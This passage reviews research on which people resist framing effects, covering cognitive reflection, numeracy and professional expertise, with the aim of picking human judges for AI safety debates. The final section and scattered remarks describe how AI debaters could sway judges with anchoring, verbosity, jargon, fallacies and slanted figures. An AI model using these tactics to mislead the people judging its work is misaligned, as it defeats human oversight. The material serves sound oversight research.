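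Three of the four parts of the belief scale give higher scores for rejecting claims, so someone who doubts everything could score above average. The fourth part gives higher scores for accepting evolution, and Pennycook and Ross cite research in which people with high CRT scores also understood science better. So reflective people probably aren't just more skeptical in general, but the overall belief score doesn't show how much of its relationship with CRT scores is due to skepticism. Some items, such as those on religion, also have no answer that everyone accepts as correct.

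The distinction matters because a debate judge has to choose a side. If a judge becomes equally doubtful of Alice and Bob, the one who seemed more convincing before will still seem more convincing. A better test would give people equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, matched for how persuasive they seem, and measure how much more often they accept the sound ones. The arguments about roses and water come closer to this than the belief scale does, although they are far simpler than the arguments in a debate.

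### Weaknesses of the test

The original CRT has only three questions, so only four scores are possible. It can't distinguish among the many people who get every question wrong, and a single lucky or careless answer can change a person's rank considerably. Longer versions help, but the part that measures reflection is still noisy. Sinayev and Peters's reflection score had a reliability of 0.54 with five questions. Raising that to 0.8 would take about 17 questions of similar quality, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. Good questions are difficult to write. Attali and Bar-Hillel note that researchers had published only a handful in more than a dozen years. Of the 12 questions they chose for having tempting answers, two did not work as intended.

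Familiarity is a more serious problem. The original questions have appeared in newspapers, university courses and many online surveys, and Sinayev and Peters cite evidence that people do better on them with experience. A candidate who remembers only that the ball costs 5 cents scores at least one out of three, which is better than the 56% of Toplak and colleagues' students who scored zero.

Changing the numbers and the story prevents people from repeating a remembered answer, but those who know the original may still recognize the trap. Attali and Bar-Hillel used altered versions of the three original questions and three newer ones. Online workers got 62% of the six right, compared with 52% for people preparing for graduate school. Attali and Bar-Hillel suspect that the workers had seen such questions before, and recommend that researchers stop using the original three to study reflection,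 at least with workers from the same website.

Even with new questions, candidates who took the test at home could look up the answers or ask an AI system, and a correct answer would then not show whether they had stopped to think. Organizations that used the CRT to choose judges would need to write new questions regularly and supervise candidates during the test.

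## Numeracy

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) partly measures skill with numbers, but psychologists also test that skill separately. Objective numeracy is how well someone answers questions about numbers and probabilities. Most of the studies below measure it with 11 questions that Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer published in 2001. In one question, participants are told that the chance of winning a car in a lottery is 1 in 1,000 and have to work out what percentage of tickets win a car (0.1%). *Health numeracy in Japan* (Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 21% of the Americans in the original study got this right, compared with 73% of its Japanese participants.

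Subjective numeracy is how good people think they are with numbers, such as fractions or percentages. It is easier to measure than actual skill, but a poor substitute for it. *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making* (Chambers, 2023) describes a large replication in which numeracy was at best weakly related to confidence. In Mandel and Kapler's experiments, self-rated numeracy also did not significantly predict susceptibility.

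The 11 questions are too easy for many educated people. In one of the studies below, university students averaged more than nine correct answers, so the test could hardly distinguish students with good numeracy from those with very good numeracy. *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* describes the newer Berlin Numeracy Test as more sensitive among students and professionals. Anyone choosing judges from people with degrees would need a test like it.

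### Converting one description into the other

We would expect numeracy to protect people from attribute framing because numerate people can work out the figure they weren't given. Suppose Bob tells a judge that a forecasting method is right in 75% of cases. A numerate judge can work out that it is wrong in 25% of cases and consider both figures when forming an opinion. A less numerate judge has only Bob's figure and the favorable impression it creates. If every judge made the conversion, Bob's choice of figure would not matter.

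The size of the framing effect would then depend on how many people convert. Suppose a change of wording produces a 20-point shift among people who don't convert and no shift among those who do. A group in which 30% convert would shift by 14 points, and one in which 80% convert would shift by 4.

Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, tested the prediction with exam results. Their participants, 100 students according to Jarrett (2006) in *Reasons to do your maths homework*, rated the performance of five psychology students on a scale from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). For instance, they read either that Emily had answered 74% of the questions correctly or that she had answered 26% incorrectly. Ratings were higher when scores were given as the percentage correct, and the difference was larger among less numerate participants. This result held after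 adjusting for self-reported college admission test scores, a rough measure of intelligence.

Zhu and Feldman published an analysis plan, then repeated four of the 2006 experiments with a much larger sample of 860 American online workers. Numerate people were again less affected by attribute framing. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a catalog of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed, but the doubtful result came from a different experiment, which tested whether people respond differently to "5 out of 100" and "5%".

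Peters and colleagues inferred from the ratings that numerate people subtract from 100, but neither result shows that they do. Numerate people might instead have a better idea of what counts as a good exam score, in which case they would resist framing only for familiar kinds of numbers.

Okamoto and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They asked 300 Japanese adults to rate the risk of an operation twice on a four-point scale, with 12 unrelated questions in between. The operation was described once as one that 991 in 1,000 people survive, and once as one that 9 in 1,000 die from. Average ratings of the two versions were almost identical among the 161 people with higher numeracy scores. They differed by 0.22 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, among the 139 with lower scores.

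However, the less numerate group shifted in the opposite direction from the usual one, judging the operation riskier when they read how many people survive. Some of them may have taken the larger number, 991, as a sign of a larger risk. If so, they were misreading the figures rather than responding to the pleasant sound of "survive". The consequence for a debate would be similar, since training can find wording that works on a judge even if psychologists would not have predicted the direction. Each person also saw both versions, so the numerate group may simply have noticed that the second question repeated the first.

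Research with children provides less support. Levin, Bossard and colleagues (2014), in *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences in understanding decision processes*, gave 176 children aged 8 to 17 both versions of three attribute-framing problems and three risky-choice framing problems, one or two weeks apart. Numeracy had no significant relationship with either kind of framing, and neither correlation was larger than 0.11. Three pairs of problems are a noisy measure of each kind of framing, so the true relationship may be stronger. But the same children's numeracy correlated at 0.38 with how well they distinguished good gambles from bad ones in a game with coins and cups, so numeracy was useful to them when the numbers favored one option.

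### Sure options and gambles

Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, examined what happens when a problem contains more than one number. They gave 108 students five problems modeled on the disease problem. Each student read all five problems in terms of either gains or losses. The students first stated their preference between the sure option and the gamble on a seven-point scale, and later rated each option separately from −3 to +3. The more numerate group had 10 or 11 correct answers on the numeracy test, and the less numerate group had five to nine.

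Framing had no significant effect on two of the problems, so the researchers concentrated on the other three. The table shows the average framing effects for those three. For the separate options, a positive figure means people found the option more attractive in the gain version. For the choice, it means they leaned further towards the gamble in the loss version.

| What people judged | Less numerate | More numerate |
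|---|---|---|
| The sure option alone | 1.27 | 0.40 |
| The gamble alone | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| The choice between them | 1.29 | 1.00 |

Rating the sure option alone is much like attribute framing, because only the description of one number changes. Numeracy reduced the framing effect on these ratings, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). It made less difference to choices, where the interaction was not significant (p = 0.07). The more numerate group also tended to like the gamble better in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts, but this difference was significant only when the analysis covered all five problems.

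The two groups seem to have reached their choices differently. Among the less numerate, the ratings of the separate options did not predict the choice, and the wording shifted it by about 1.3 points regardless of the ratings. Among the more numerate, both ratings predicted the choice. Multiplying the strength of each relationship by the corresponding shift in the table gives 0.44 × 0.40 + 0.43 × 0.50 ≈ 0.4, so the ratings account for about 0.4 points of this group's one-point framing effect. The wording had a further effect of about 0.6 points.

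Peters and Levin describe the numerate group's choices as "almost completely accounted for" by their ratings. That is reasonable for the disease problem, where the wording had little further effect, but it overstates the average result. Also, everyone chose before rating the options, so numerate students may just have been better at giving ratings that matched their choices.

A larger study, *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues, 2024), found that risky-choice framing had a stronger effect on more numerate people. It surveyed 2,813 American adults in May 2023, just after the White House and Republican negotiators had agreed to raise the limit on government debt. Participants imagined that the decision would affect 6 million jobs and considered two deals modeled on the disease problem. In the gain version, one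 deal would preserve 2 million jobs for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of preserving all 6 million.

Overall, 67% chose the certain deal in the gain version and 59% chose the gamble in the loss version. The next table gives the percentages that Fitz and colleagues' model predicts after adjusting for education, politics, personality and other characteristics. The last column gives the framing effect, which is the drop in the share choosing the certain deal between the gain and loss versions.

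| Group | Certain deal, gain version | Gamble, loss version | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 63% | 56% | 63 − 44 = 19 points |
| More numerate | 72% | 63% | 72 − 37 = 35 points |

Careless answers could explain some of this. People who click at random do badly on a numeracy test and also show no framing effect, so they would make the less numerate group look resistant. Fitz and colleagues removed 650 people who failed an attention check, but a single check won't catch everyone. Random answers seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, because about 46% of the remaining less numerate group would have had to answer that way, assuming the others shifted by 35 points.

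A high need for cognition (NFC), or enjoyment of thinking, did not protect numerate people from framing either. In the loss version, as NFC increased, the predicted share choosing the gamble rose from 51% to 74% among the more numerate and fell from 76% to 37% among the less numerate. A much smaller study by Simon and colleagues had suggested instead that people high in both NFC and mathematical skill are not affected by framing. The new pattern also needs confirmation, because it did not appear in the gain version and NFC was, unusually, lower among the more numerate.

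### Why the two kinds of framing may differ

In attribute framing, a reader who converts the number has all the information in the other version. Someone who knows that Emily got 26% wrong also knows that she got 74% right, and has nothing else to decide. In a risky choice, a reader can convert 2 million jobs preserved into 4 million lost and still not know which option to choose. The gamble preserves ⅓ × 6 million = 2 million jobs on average, the same as the certain option, so the choice has to depend on something other than the arithmetic.

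Fuzzy-trace theory offers a possible explanation, which is that people store both the exact numbers and a simpler meaning, or gist, and prefer to rely on the gist. In the gain version, the gist is a choice between saving some jobs and saving either some or none, which favors the certain deal. In the loss version, it is a choice between losing some jobs and losing either some or none, which favors the gamble. Knowing how to calculate doesn't change either gist. To support the theory, *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people often became indifferent between the options when the description of the gamble left out the part about saving nobody.

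Reyna and colleagues tested the theory on 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. The accountants work with numbers every day and their training includes the mathematics of rational choice, but they still showed clear framing effects on risky choices. Among the students, those with higher CRT scores showed stronger framing effects.

This account explains why numeracy might fail to reduce risky-choice framing, but not why it would increase it. Fitz and colleagues suggest that numerate people may see a larger difference between impossible and possible outcomes, or concentrate on calculations. *The decision paradoxes motivating prospect theory* (2019) reports a similar result, stating in its full title that these paradoxes become more common with numerical ability.

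Differences in numeracy between the samples may also matter. A score of eight out of 11 would put someone in the less numerate group in Peters and Levin's study but in the more numerate group in Fitz and colleagues', where the median was seven. Hardly any of Peters and Levin's participants found the numeracy questions very difficult.

Numerate people can also make mistakes that others avoid. In another of the 2006 experiments, one bet offered a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing, so it was worth $1.75 on average. A second bet was the same except that the loser paid 5 cents, which lowered its average value to about $1.71. People found the second bet more attractive, and this preference was stronger among the numerate. Peters and colleagues think numerate people get stronger feelings from comparing numbers, and $9 seems impressive beside 5 cents. Zhu and Feldman reproduced this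 result too. A debater could exploit this effect by mentioning a trivial drawback next to a benefit.

The evidence on attribute framing is probably more relevant to debate. Judges mostly decide whether a claim is true, and a claim about an error rate is more like Emily's exam score than a gamble. Numeracy should help less in a debate about which of two risky plans to adopt, and it may do harm.

### Whether numerate people defend their own side

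A further problem is that numerical skill might help a judge who already has an opinion find reasons to reject evidence he dislikes, rather than find the truth. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue that it does in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, and call the effect motivated numeracy.

Their experiment used a table of results that is easy to misread. In the neutral version, the table was about a new cream for skin rashes. The figures below are invented, and participants saw only the counts, not the percentages.

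| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 50 | 10 | 83% |

The figures are evidence against the cream, because a larger share of the patients who did not use it improved. Readers have to compare proportions to see this, since the counts for users alone (150 improved and 50 got worse) make the cream look successful. In the political version, the same numbers showed how many cities with and without a gun-control ban had seen crime go up or down.

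The experiment's 1,111 participants came from a representative sample of Americans. Numerate people did substantially better than others at interpreting the skin-cream results. With the gun-control results, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed more about the same data than less numerate ones did.

Later studies have not consistently reproduced this finding. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people's politics influenced their answers, but did not find that the influence was stronger among more numerate people. A reply published by Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), objected that the replication had only 66 participants, all students, of whom 1% were conservative.

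The objection is strong. Motivated numeracy is an interaction between numeracy, politics and which side the data support. Dividing each in two gives eight groups. If 66 people were spread evenly over them, the interaction would have a standard error of about 49 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed even a very large effect. But the original estimate was not very precise either. If half of the 1,111 participants read the gun-control version, the same rough calculation gives a standard error of 17 points. An analysis that uses people's exact scores would be somewhat more precise.

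*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) provides more serious evidence against the claim that numeracy makes political bias worse. The study used an analysis fixed in advance and a sample large enough to give a good chance of detecting the effect, but did not reproduce it. The claim is therefore doubtful.

Even if that claim is wrong, numeracy may not remove the bias. Ballarini and Sloman still found that people favored their own side. A numeracy test could identify judges who can read a table of results correctly, but an organization would also have to find out whether they cared which way the results came out.

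### The parts of a debate that numeracy covers

Conversion works only when the altered wording concerns a number and the transcript contains enough information to recover the other version. The table gives examples of edits that don't change the underlying facts.

| One wording | Another wording | Can a numerate judge convert between them? |
|---|---|---|
| "Right in 75% of cases" | "Wrong in 25% of cases" | Yes, by subtraction |
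| "150 users improved" | "75% of users improved" | Yes, if the transcript gives the number of users |
| "Doubles the risk" | "Adds one case in 10,000" | Only if the transcript gives the original risk |
| "A known limitation" | "A serious flaw" | No |
| "The evidence clearly shows" | "The evidence seems to show" | No |

Numeracy could help a judge with much of a debate about scientific research, including success rates, sample sizes, risks and estimates of uncertainty. But debaters who gain from framing would have a reason to choose figures that are hard to convert, or to leave out the total needed to convert them. A numerate judge might notice that the total is missing, and an opponent could supply it.

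Judges may not need to do this arithmetic themselves. Okamoto and colleagues mention research on giving patients both the positive and the negative form of a risk. Similarly, debate software could add "wrong in 25% of cases" wherever a debater writes "right in 75%". This would give less numerate judges the information that numerate ones are thought to work out, and it would probably be cheaper than rejecting every candidate with a low score.

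Neither approach would help with the rest of the transcript. The debate about Alaska and Bali contains only one number, the two weeks that an expedited passport takes, and the verdict depends on much else. The judge has nothing to calculate when Bob wins with an emotional point that Alice has not answered, or when Alice changes the meaning of a word from one sub-claim to the next.

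## Domain expertise

A judge who knows the subject may not need to do any arithmetic. A surgeon who hears that an operation has a 10% death rate already knows whether that is high for that kind of operation. She will also notice if a debater uses a surgical term in two different senses.

Knowledge of this kind is domain expertise in the strict sense. People also call someone an expert for having practice at a kind of decision, as fund managers have at choosing between safe and risky investments, or for having skill at evaluating arguments, as philosophers do. A person can have the knowledge, the practice, or the skill without the other two.

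Three kinds of expertise would protect a judge in different ways. Subject knowledge gives the judge something to check claims against. Practice may give the judge settled preferences, such as a fixed rule about how much risk to accept, that apply however a debater describes the options. Skill with arguments may let the judge recognize bad reasoning even on an unfamiliar subject.

A weighted average shows how subject knowledge might work. Suppose a judge rates a treatment from 0 to 100. Let *k* be the rating she would give from her own knowledge, *m* the rating suggested by the debater's description, and *w* the weight she gives to the description. Her final rating is

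(1 − *w*) × *k* + *w* × *m*.

If a change of wording moves *m* by 20 points, a judge's rating moves by 20 × *w*, where *w* is the weight she gives the description. The rating moves by 6 points for a specialist whose *w* is 0.3 and by 18 for a newcomer whose *w* is 0.9. But if the specialist gives good evidence the same low weight, she will also be slower to accept a correction when she starts out wrong.

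### Physicians

Tversky and Kahneman found no sign that medical training reduced the framing effect in the lung cancer problem, but the comparison wasn't very precise. If half of each group read each version, the difference between the effects for the 424 physicians and the 238 patients had a standard error of about 7 points. The effect could have been up to about 14 points smaller for physicians without being detected, and 14 points is more than half of the overall effect of 26 points.

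Physicians also had little chance to use their medical knowledge on this problem. They were given the survival figures and had to say which treatment they would want for themselves, and medical knowledge doesn't settle whether a 10% risk of dying now is worth taking for the chance of a longer life.

Research on how doctors read trial results is a better test of the effect of subject knowledge. Suppose a drug lowers the yearly risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A drug company can say that the drug halves the risk (the relative reduction), that it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or that 1,000 people must take it for a year to prevent one stroke (the number needed to treat). The review *What do we know about communicating risk?* reports that several studies have found relative figures to influence health professionals' decisions much more than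 the other two.

Patients respond similarly. The review describes a study in which people with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they read the relative reduction, but 23% refused when they read the absolute reduction and 32% when they read the number needed to treat.

Unlike most laypeople, a specialist often knows the original risk and could use it to convert a relative figure into an absolute one. Professionals still respond strongly to relative figures, which suggests that they don't always use this knowledge when a description doesn't prompt them to. The review doesn't report whether they respond less strongly than patients do.

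*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* tested roughly 80 students and 90 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) in Argentina, and found that framing could affect both groups' decisions in medical cases. Attribute framing seemed to be among the hardest effects to eliminate, even after instruction in statistics.

There is hardly any experimental evidence on framing effects in emergency medicine. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only three studies that reported them, and one of those relied on ten interviews, five of which contained examples.

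### Courtroom judges

Courtroom judges resemble debate judges more closely than doctors do, since they hear two sides and decide between them, and they have practice doing so. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). The study's framing problem concerned a copyright case about to go to trial, as Rachlinski and Wistrich describe in *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (2018).

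The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning $200,000, and each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees at trial. Half of the judges advised the plaintiff, who could settle for $60,000. Going to trial was worth 0.5 × $200,000 − $50,000 = $50,000 on average. The other half advised the defendant, who could settle by paying $140,000. A trial would cost him 0.5 × $200,000 + $50,000 = $150,000 on average. Settling was therefore $10,000 better than a trial for either party. The judges were nevertheless more inclined to recommend settling to the plaintiff, who was choosing between gains, than to the defendant, who was choosing between losses.

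This effect was smaller than researchers had found when other people considered similar problems. The judges were also somewhat better than laypeople at avoiding the inverse fallacy, which means confusing the chance of the evidence given guilt with the chance of guilt given the evidence. The study did not report a similar advantage for the other three biases it covered, which included hindsight bias and anchoring (basing an estimate on an irrelevant starting figure). All five biases significantly affected the judges' decisions.

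Rachlinski and Wistrich later ran eight experiments with a total of 1,186 judges, who read invented cases at training conferences. Each judge saw one of two versions of a case. The table gives the results of four of the experiments.

| What the judges decided | Version with a missed gain | Version with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a consultant's new salary was unfair | 5% raise with 12% inflation: 0 of 20 said unfair | 7% cut with no inflation: 9 of 20 said unfair |
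| Whether to cancel a sale made by mistake | Seller charged $1 for a $38,000 video game: 13 of 32 would cancel | Buyer paid $38,000 for a $1 game: 14 of 17 would cancel |
| Whether a college had discriminated by age | It did not hire an applicant: 10 of 69 said yes | It dismissed an employee: 22 of 74 said yes |
| How much a contractor owed for abandoning a job | He left to earn $1,000 more: $10,400 on average | He left to avoid losing $1,000: $8,000 on average |

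The first three differences were statistically significant, and the fourth fell just short (p = 0.06). Long service evidently did not prevent these differences, since the judges in the first three experiments had spent medians of 13, 9 and 14 years on the bench.

However, the two versions of each case differ in more than wording. A 5% raise with 12% inflation reduces what a salary can buy by about 6% (1 − 1.05/1.12), which is close to a 7% cut. But a consultant with fixed mortgage payments would be better off with the raise. Losing a job also disrupts a person's life more than failing to get one. In the video game case, Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that some judges may have suspected fraud when a seller displayed a worthless game among valuable ones.

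Verdict stability concerns edits that leave the evidence unchanged, so a change of verdict in these cases isn't necessarily a failure of stability. The experiments are better evidence that judges respond to facts the law treats as irrelevant. In the contractor case, for example, damages are supposed to compensate the customer, whose losses were the same whatever the contractor's reason for leaving.

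In an earlier experiment that came closer to changing only the words, 38 administrative law judges in New York City considered a landlord who charged different amounts for different methods of payment. Of the judges told that he added a $50 surcharge for using a credit card, 47% called the system unfair, compared with 5% of those told that he gave a $50 discount for paying cash. The difference is large, although each group had only about 19 judges. The question was about fairness, though, so the judges had no legal rule to apply.

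Most of these experiments had no comparison group, so they can't show whether judges are less susceptible than other people. The contractor case was adapted from a study of laypeople, who reacted more strongly to the contractor's motive than the judges did. But the laypeople had to imagine being the customer and were not asked to award damages under the law.

Courtroom judges' general reasoning also seems far from exceptional. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) gave trial judges the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). They argue that judges usually decide by intuition and only sometimes override it by deliberating. According to Mass Law Blog, written by a lawyer, 31% of the judges got all three questions wrong and 15% got all three right. They did better than the students tested by Toplak and colleagues, 56% of whom got none right. The blogger objects that lawyers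 may be good at a different kind of analysis that doesn't carry over to mathematics.

But some of the problems in the 2007 research were legal ones. ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making* summarizes the finding that absurd settlement demands and unrelated limits on damages can sway judges. A debater could do the same by opening with an extreme number, even if the opponent later refutes it.

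### Intelligence officers

Practice at risky decisions might even increase susceptibility to framing. A 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues tested intelligence officers, whose work involves assessing uncertain threats. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* that the officers were more likely to show framing effects in the disease problem than college students or other adults without their expertise.

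Fuzzy-trace theory, which also offered an explanation for framing effects among accountants, predicts this result. It holds that people rely more on the gist of a problem as they gain experience. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* describes supporting evidence from children. When researchers show the odds on a spinner and put toy prizes on its sections, children choose roughly according to each option's average value. Framing effects emerge later, as people come to think in simple categories such as "some risk" and "no risk". If this tendency keeps growing with professional experience, people who make risky decisions for a living could be especially susceptible to framing.

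This gives reason to doubt that practice produces settled preferences, but it isn't strong evidence that experts are worse in general. The disease problem is about public health, so the officers were working outside their subject. Larger comparisons have also found no consistent difference between groups. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies and about 30,000 participants, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that it found no significant effect of participant group on the size of framing effects. In his later review, Kühberger concludes that research on experience gives no consistent picture either.

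A meta-analysis that treats professionals as one group may miss an advantage that experts have only in their own field if many of them answered questions about unfamiliar subjects.

### Philosophers

Philosophers are a more demanding test because they study moral dilemmas professionally and are trained in argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on the CRT, and another study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than groups such as schoolteachers.

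Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem was a version of the disease problem with 800 lives at stake, and another concerned a nuclear accident. The table shows how many people chose the gamble in the first such problem they saw.

| Group | "Will be saved" | "Will die" | Framing effect |
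|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The seven-point difference between the groups was not significant. If each group was split evenly between the two wordings, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% confidence interval from philosophers being about 3 points less susceptible to about 17 points more susceptible. This is good evidence that philosophical training gives little or no protection on these problems.

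Participants also rated two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone can save them by switching the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the other, by pushing a hiker into its path. The order of the versions should not affect whether they are morally equivalent. But 24% of all participants gave them the same rating when the switch came first, compared with 45% when it came second. The order effect was not significantly smaller among philosophers.

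Professors who specialized in ethics did no better. When the switch came first, 26% of them gave their two dilemmas the same rating, compared with 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. (These figures include people who read a third version, in which a trapdoor drops someone onto the track.) The specialists seem to have been more susceptible, but the comparison included only 99 of them, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

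The experiment gave participants several advantages that a debate judge might not have. Half of them were told to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about 70% longer than the control group on the first framing problem, and twice as long on the first trolley problem, but the delay and instructions reduced neither framing nor order effects.

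About 62% of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects, 26% said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, and 13% claimed expertise in it. None of these groups was detectably less susceptible to the biases the experiment tested. The self-described experts numbered only about 65, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large advantage. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of choosing debate judges by self-reported expertise.

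The philosophers may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the sure option in that version and the gamble in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second problem, where choices instead moved closer to an even split. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

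Their earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), had found similar order effects in philosophers and two comparison groups. It also found that the order of the dilemmas affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One of these was the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Support for it was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this difference; the figures were 59% and 62%. So order reliably changes philosophers' judgments of individual cases, but it is less clear that it changes their principles.

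### Whether experts do better in their own field

Some philosophers defend their use of intuition by arguing that experiments on laypeople don't apply to experts. Tobia et al. point out that this defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning that irrelevant factors influence them less.

Experts can judge differently from non-experts without being less biased. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe a study by Tobia and colleagues of actor-observer bias, the tendency to judge one's own actions differently from someone else's. Philosophers and non-philosophers showed biases of about the same size, but in opposite directions. An organization that compared only average verdicts might mistake such a difference for better judgment.

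*Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) also found that philosophers' judgments about free will varied with their personalities, despite their expertise. The guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* on Daily Nous says that further research has confirmed that order influences moral philosophers as much as it influences other people. It suggests that the appeal to expertise may only have given philosophers time to look for a better defense.

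Moral dilemmas may be an unfair test of expertise, however, because nobody finds out whether a philosopher's answer was right, whereas doctors in an intensive care unit learn whether their patients survive. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* asked doctors and surrogates, who make decisions for patients too ill to make their own, to predict which patients would leave the hospital alive. The question was about either the chance of surviving or the chance of dying.

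The table shows how well they distinguished the patients who lived from those who died. The score is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen survivor better odds of living than a randomly chosen patient who died. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Who made the prediction | Asked about survival | Asked about death |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Residents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Intensive care fellows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
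| Senior intensive care physicians | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The doctors predicted better than chance under both wordings, but the surrogates did so only when asked about survival. This is some of the best evidence that experts are protected from framing on factual questions in their own field. However, the surrogates' scores are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 0.56 to 0.80 and 0.42 to 0.69, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The scores also depend only on how people ranked the patients. If a doctor rated every patient's chance of survival 20 points higher under one wording, her score would not change.

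Consumer research supports the idea that independent knowledge helps people resist framing. Kühberger reports that attribute framing has less effect, or none, when people can try a product for themselves. Someone who has tasted the ground beef depends less on whether the label says "75% lean" or "25% fat". In the weighted average, tasting gives them their own *k* and lowers *w*. Rachlinski and Wistrich also cite the economist John List's work on market experience, which suggests that experts are less prone to loss aversion (feeling losses more strongly than equal gains).

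Subject knowledge therefore probably protects people most when a question has a factual answer and they have seen how many similar cases turned out. It seems to offer little protection when they must choose between values or risks. The research on relative risk doesn't fit this pattern well, since it concerns facts that health professionals should understand. An expert may need both the relevant knowledge and a reason to think of it.

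### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

Expertise may protect judges from framing in their own field, but debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone. Suppose an AI system proposes a drug that works by a mechanism nobody has studied. A pharmacologist knows nothing about this mechanism, so she might give the debaters' descriptions a weight of 0.8. A change of wording that shifts the descriptions' apparent strength by 20 points would then shift her judgment by 16 points, compared with 18 for the newcomer whose weight is 0.9. The weights are invented, but subject knowledge must help less as a question moves further beyond it.

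Expertise may become useful again when debaters break the question down. In the caffeine example, a rater who knew nothing about caffeine but was trained in research methods could judge whether a study had a serious flaw. An organization could send each leaf question to a suitable specialist, as long as the question falls within an existing field and the specialist can understand it without the rest of the debate.

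The specialists would still have to be extremely reliable, since the worst-case limit in the earlier example was one wrong leaf in 640. The senior physicians' score of 0.85 means they ranked about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Predicting deaths is harder than many leaf questions would be, but the comparison suggests how far ordinary professional skill may be from what the theory requires.

Specialists can also share weaknesses. If most doctors overreact to relative risk, a panel of doctors will probably do the same. Alice could exploit this by stating her sub-claims as relative risks. A mixed panel might share fewer errors, although its members would know less about the subject on average.

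Buhl and colleagues' safety case excludes research questions that involve value judgments, so subject knowledge matters more than settled preferences for the questions it covers. Practice at judging debates could be more useful, but judges would need feedback to learn from it.

That leaves skill at evaluating arguments, which Irving and Askell hoped would transfer between subjects better than knowledge does. The philosophers' results are discouraging but don't refute that hope. The disease and trolley problems asked people to choose an option or rate an action, and contained no argument to evaluate. A philosopher who is easily swayed by "will be saved" might still notice that a debater's conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Researchers could test this by giving philosophers and other academics sound and unsound arguments on a subject unfamiliar to both groups, with each argument worded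 both neutrally and with a slant. If philosophers were better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, and the slanted wording reduced their accuracy less, that would support choosing judges for this skill.

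## Which judges are swayed in AI debate experiments

In most framing research, people choose an option or rate a description. In more recent experiments, they judge debates, usually argued by AI systems. These experiments show how much rhetoric changes verdicts and how that effect varies with a few of the judges' characteristics.

### How far rhetoric moves verdicts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closest to measuring verdict stability in a debate. They chose four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, AI models wrote a debate in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then used a model to rewrite one side's speeches so that they exploited one of four biases:

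- anchoring, or giving too much weight to information that comes first
- verbosity bias, or preferring longer answers
- fallacy oversight, or failing to notice faulty reasoning
- pro-jargon bias, or treating technical language as a sign of expertise.

They altered the truthful side in half of the cases and the other side in the rest. The 369 online participants each read one debate, either an original or one of 64 altered versions, and decided who was guilty. A correct verdict earned them a 50-cent bonus.

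| Which side the researchers altered | Judges | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker's | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker's | 149 | 49.7% |

The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which is half the 17.2-point gap between the last two rows. A framing effect is the same kind of gap, and it was about 17 points for online workers given Mandel and Kapler's investment problem. The limits in debate theory can require this gap to be less than 0.2 points.

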